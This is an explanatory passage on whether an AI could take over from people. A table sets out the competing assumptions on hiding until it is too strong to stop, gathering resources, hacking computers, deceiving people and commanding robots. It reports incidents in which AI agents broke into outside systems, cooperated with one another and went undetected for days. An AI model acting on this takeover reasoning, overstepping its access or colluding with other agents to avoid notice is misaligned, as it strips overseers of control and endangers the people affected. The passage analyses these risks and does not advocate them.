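The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning for themselves over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The incidents of July 2026 were evidence of progress at getting into real-world systems and, for a few days, at escaping notice, but not at resisting shutdown.

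Physical action could also become easier for an AI without any improvement in its thinking. RAND warns elsewhere that a software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. There are still far too few humanoid robots for that, but their number depends on what people buy.

The two sides disagree about how far an AI's thinking would exceed people's. Even if they agreed about that, they could still disagree about whether it would win, because they make different assumptions about five other things:

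| Condition | Those who think an AI could win assume | Those who doubt it assume | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | The AI is far ahead of whole organisations at strategy, invention and persuasion | It is ahead of individuals, but less so of groups with good tools | Chess engines are over 800 rating points above the best person. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Neither tests strategy in the real world |
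| Time before detection | It stays hidden until it is too strong to stop | Gaining resources leaves traces that people notice | OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers a week after the July attack ended. AISI discovered its incident three days after it began |
| Starting resources | A network connection and a little money are enough | People start with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority | A chatbot received $50,000 as a gift. An AI-run shop lost money in 2025, and its successors mostly stopped doing so |
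| Routes to action | Hacked computers and hired or deceived people, then robots | Every route needs people's help or much better robots | Agents have broken into outside systems. The best robot software fully completed 12.4 per cent of simulated household tasks |
| Other AI systems in opposition | They join the attacker or are too weak to stop it | They help people to defend themselves | OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another in July. No real conflict has tested whose side defending systems would take |
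| Willingness of people to hand over control | They give AI more access because it is profitable | They restrict access, and owners keep the profits and the final say | AISI gave agents internet access with safety filters off for a test. OpenAI retired GPT-4o although users protested |
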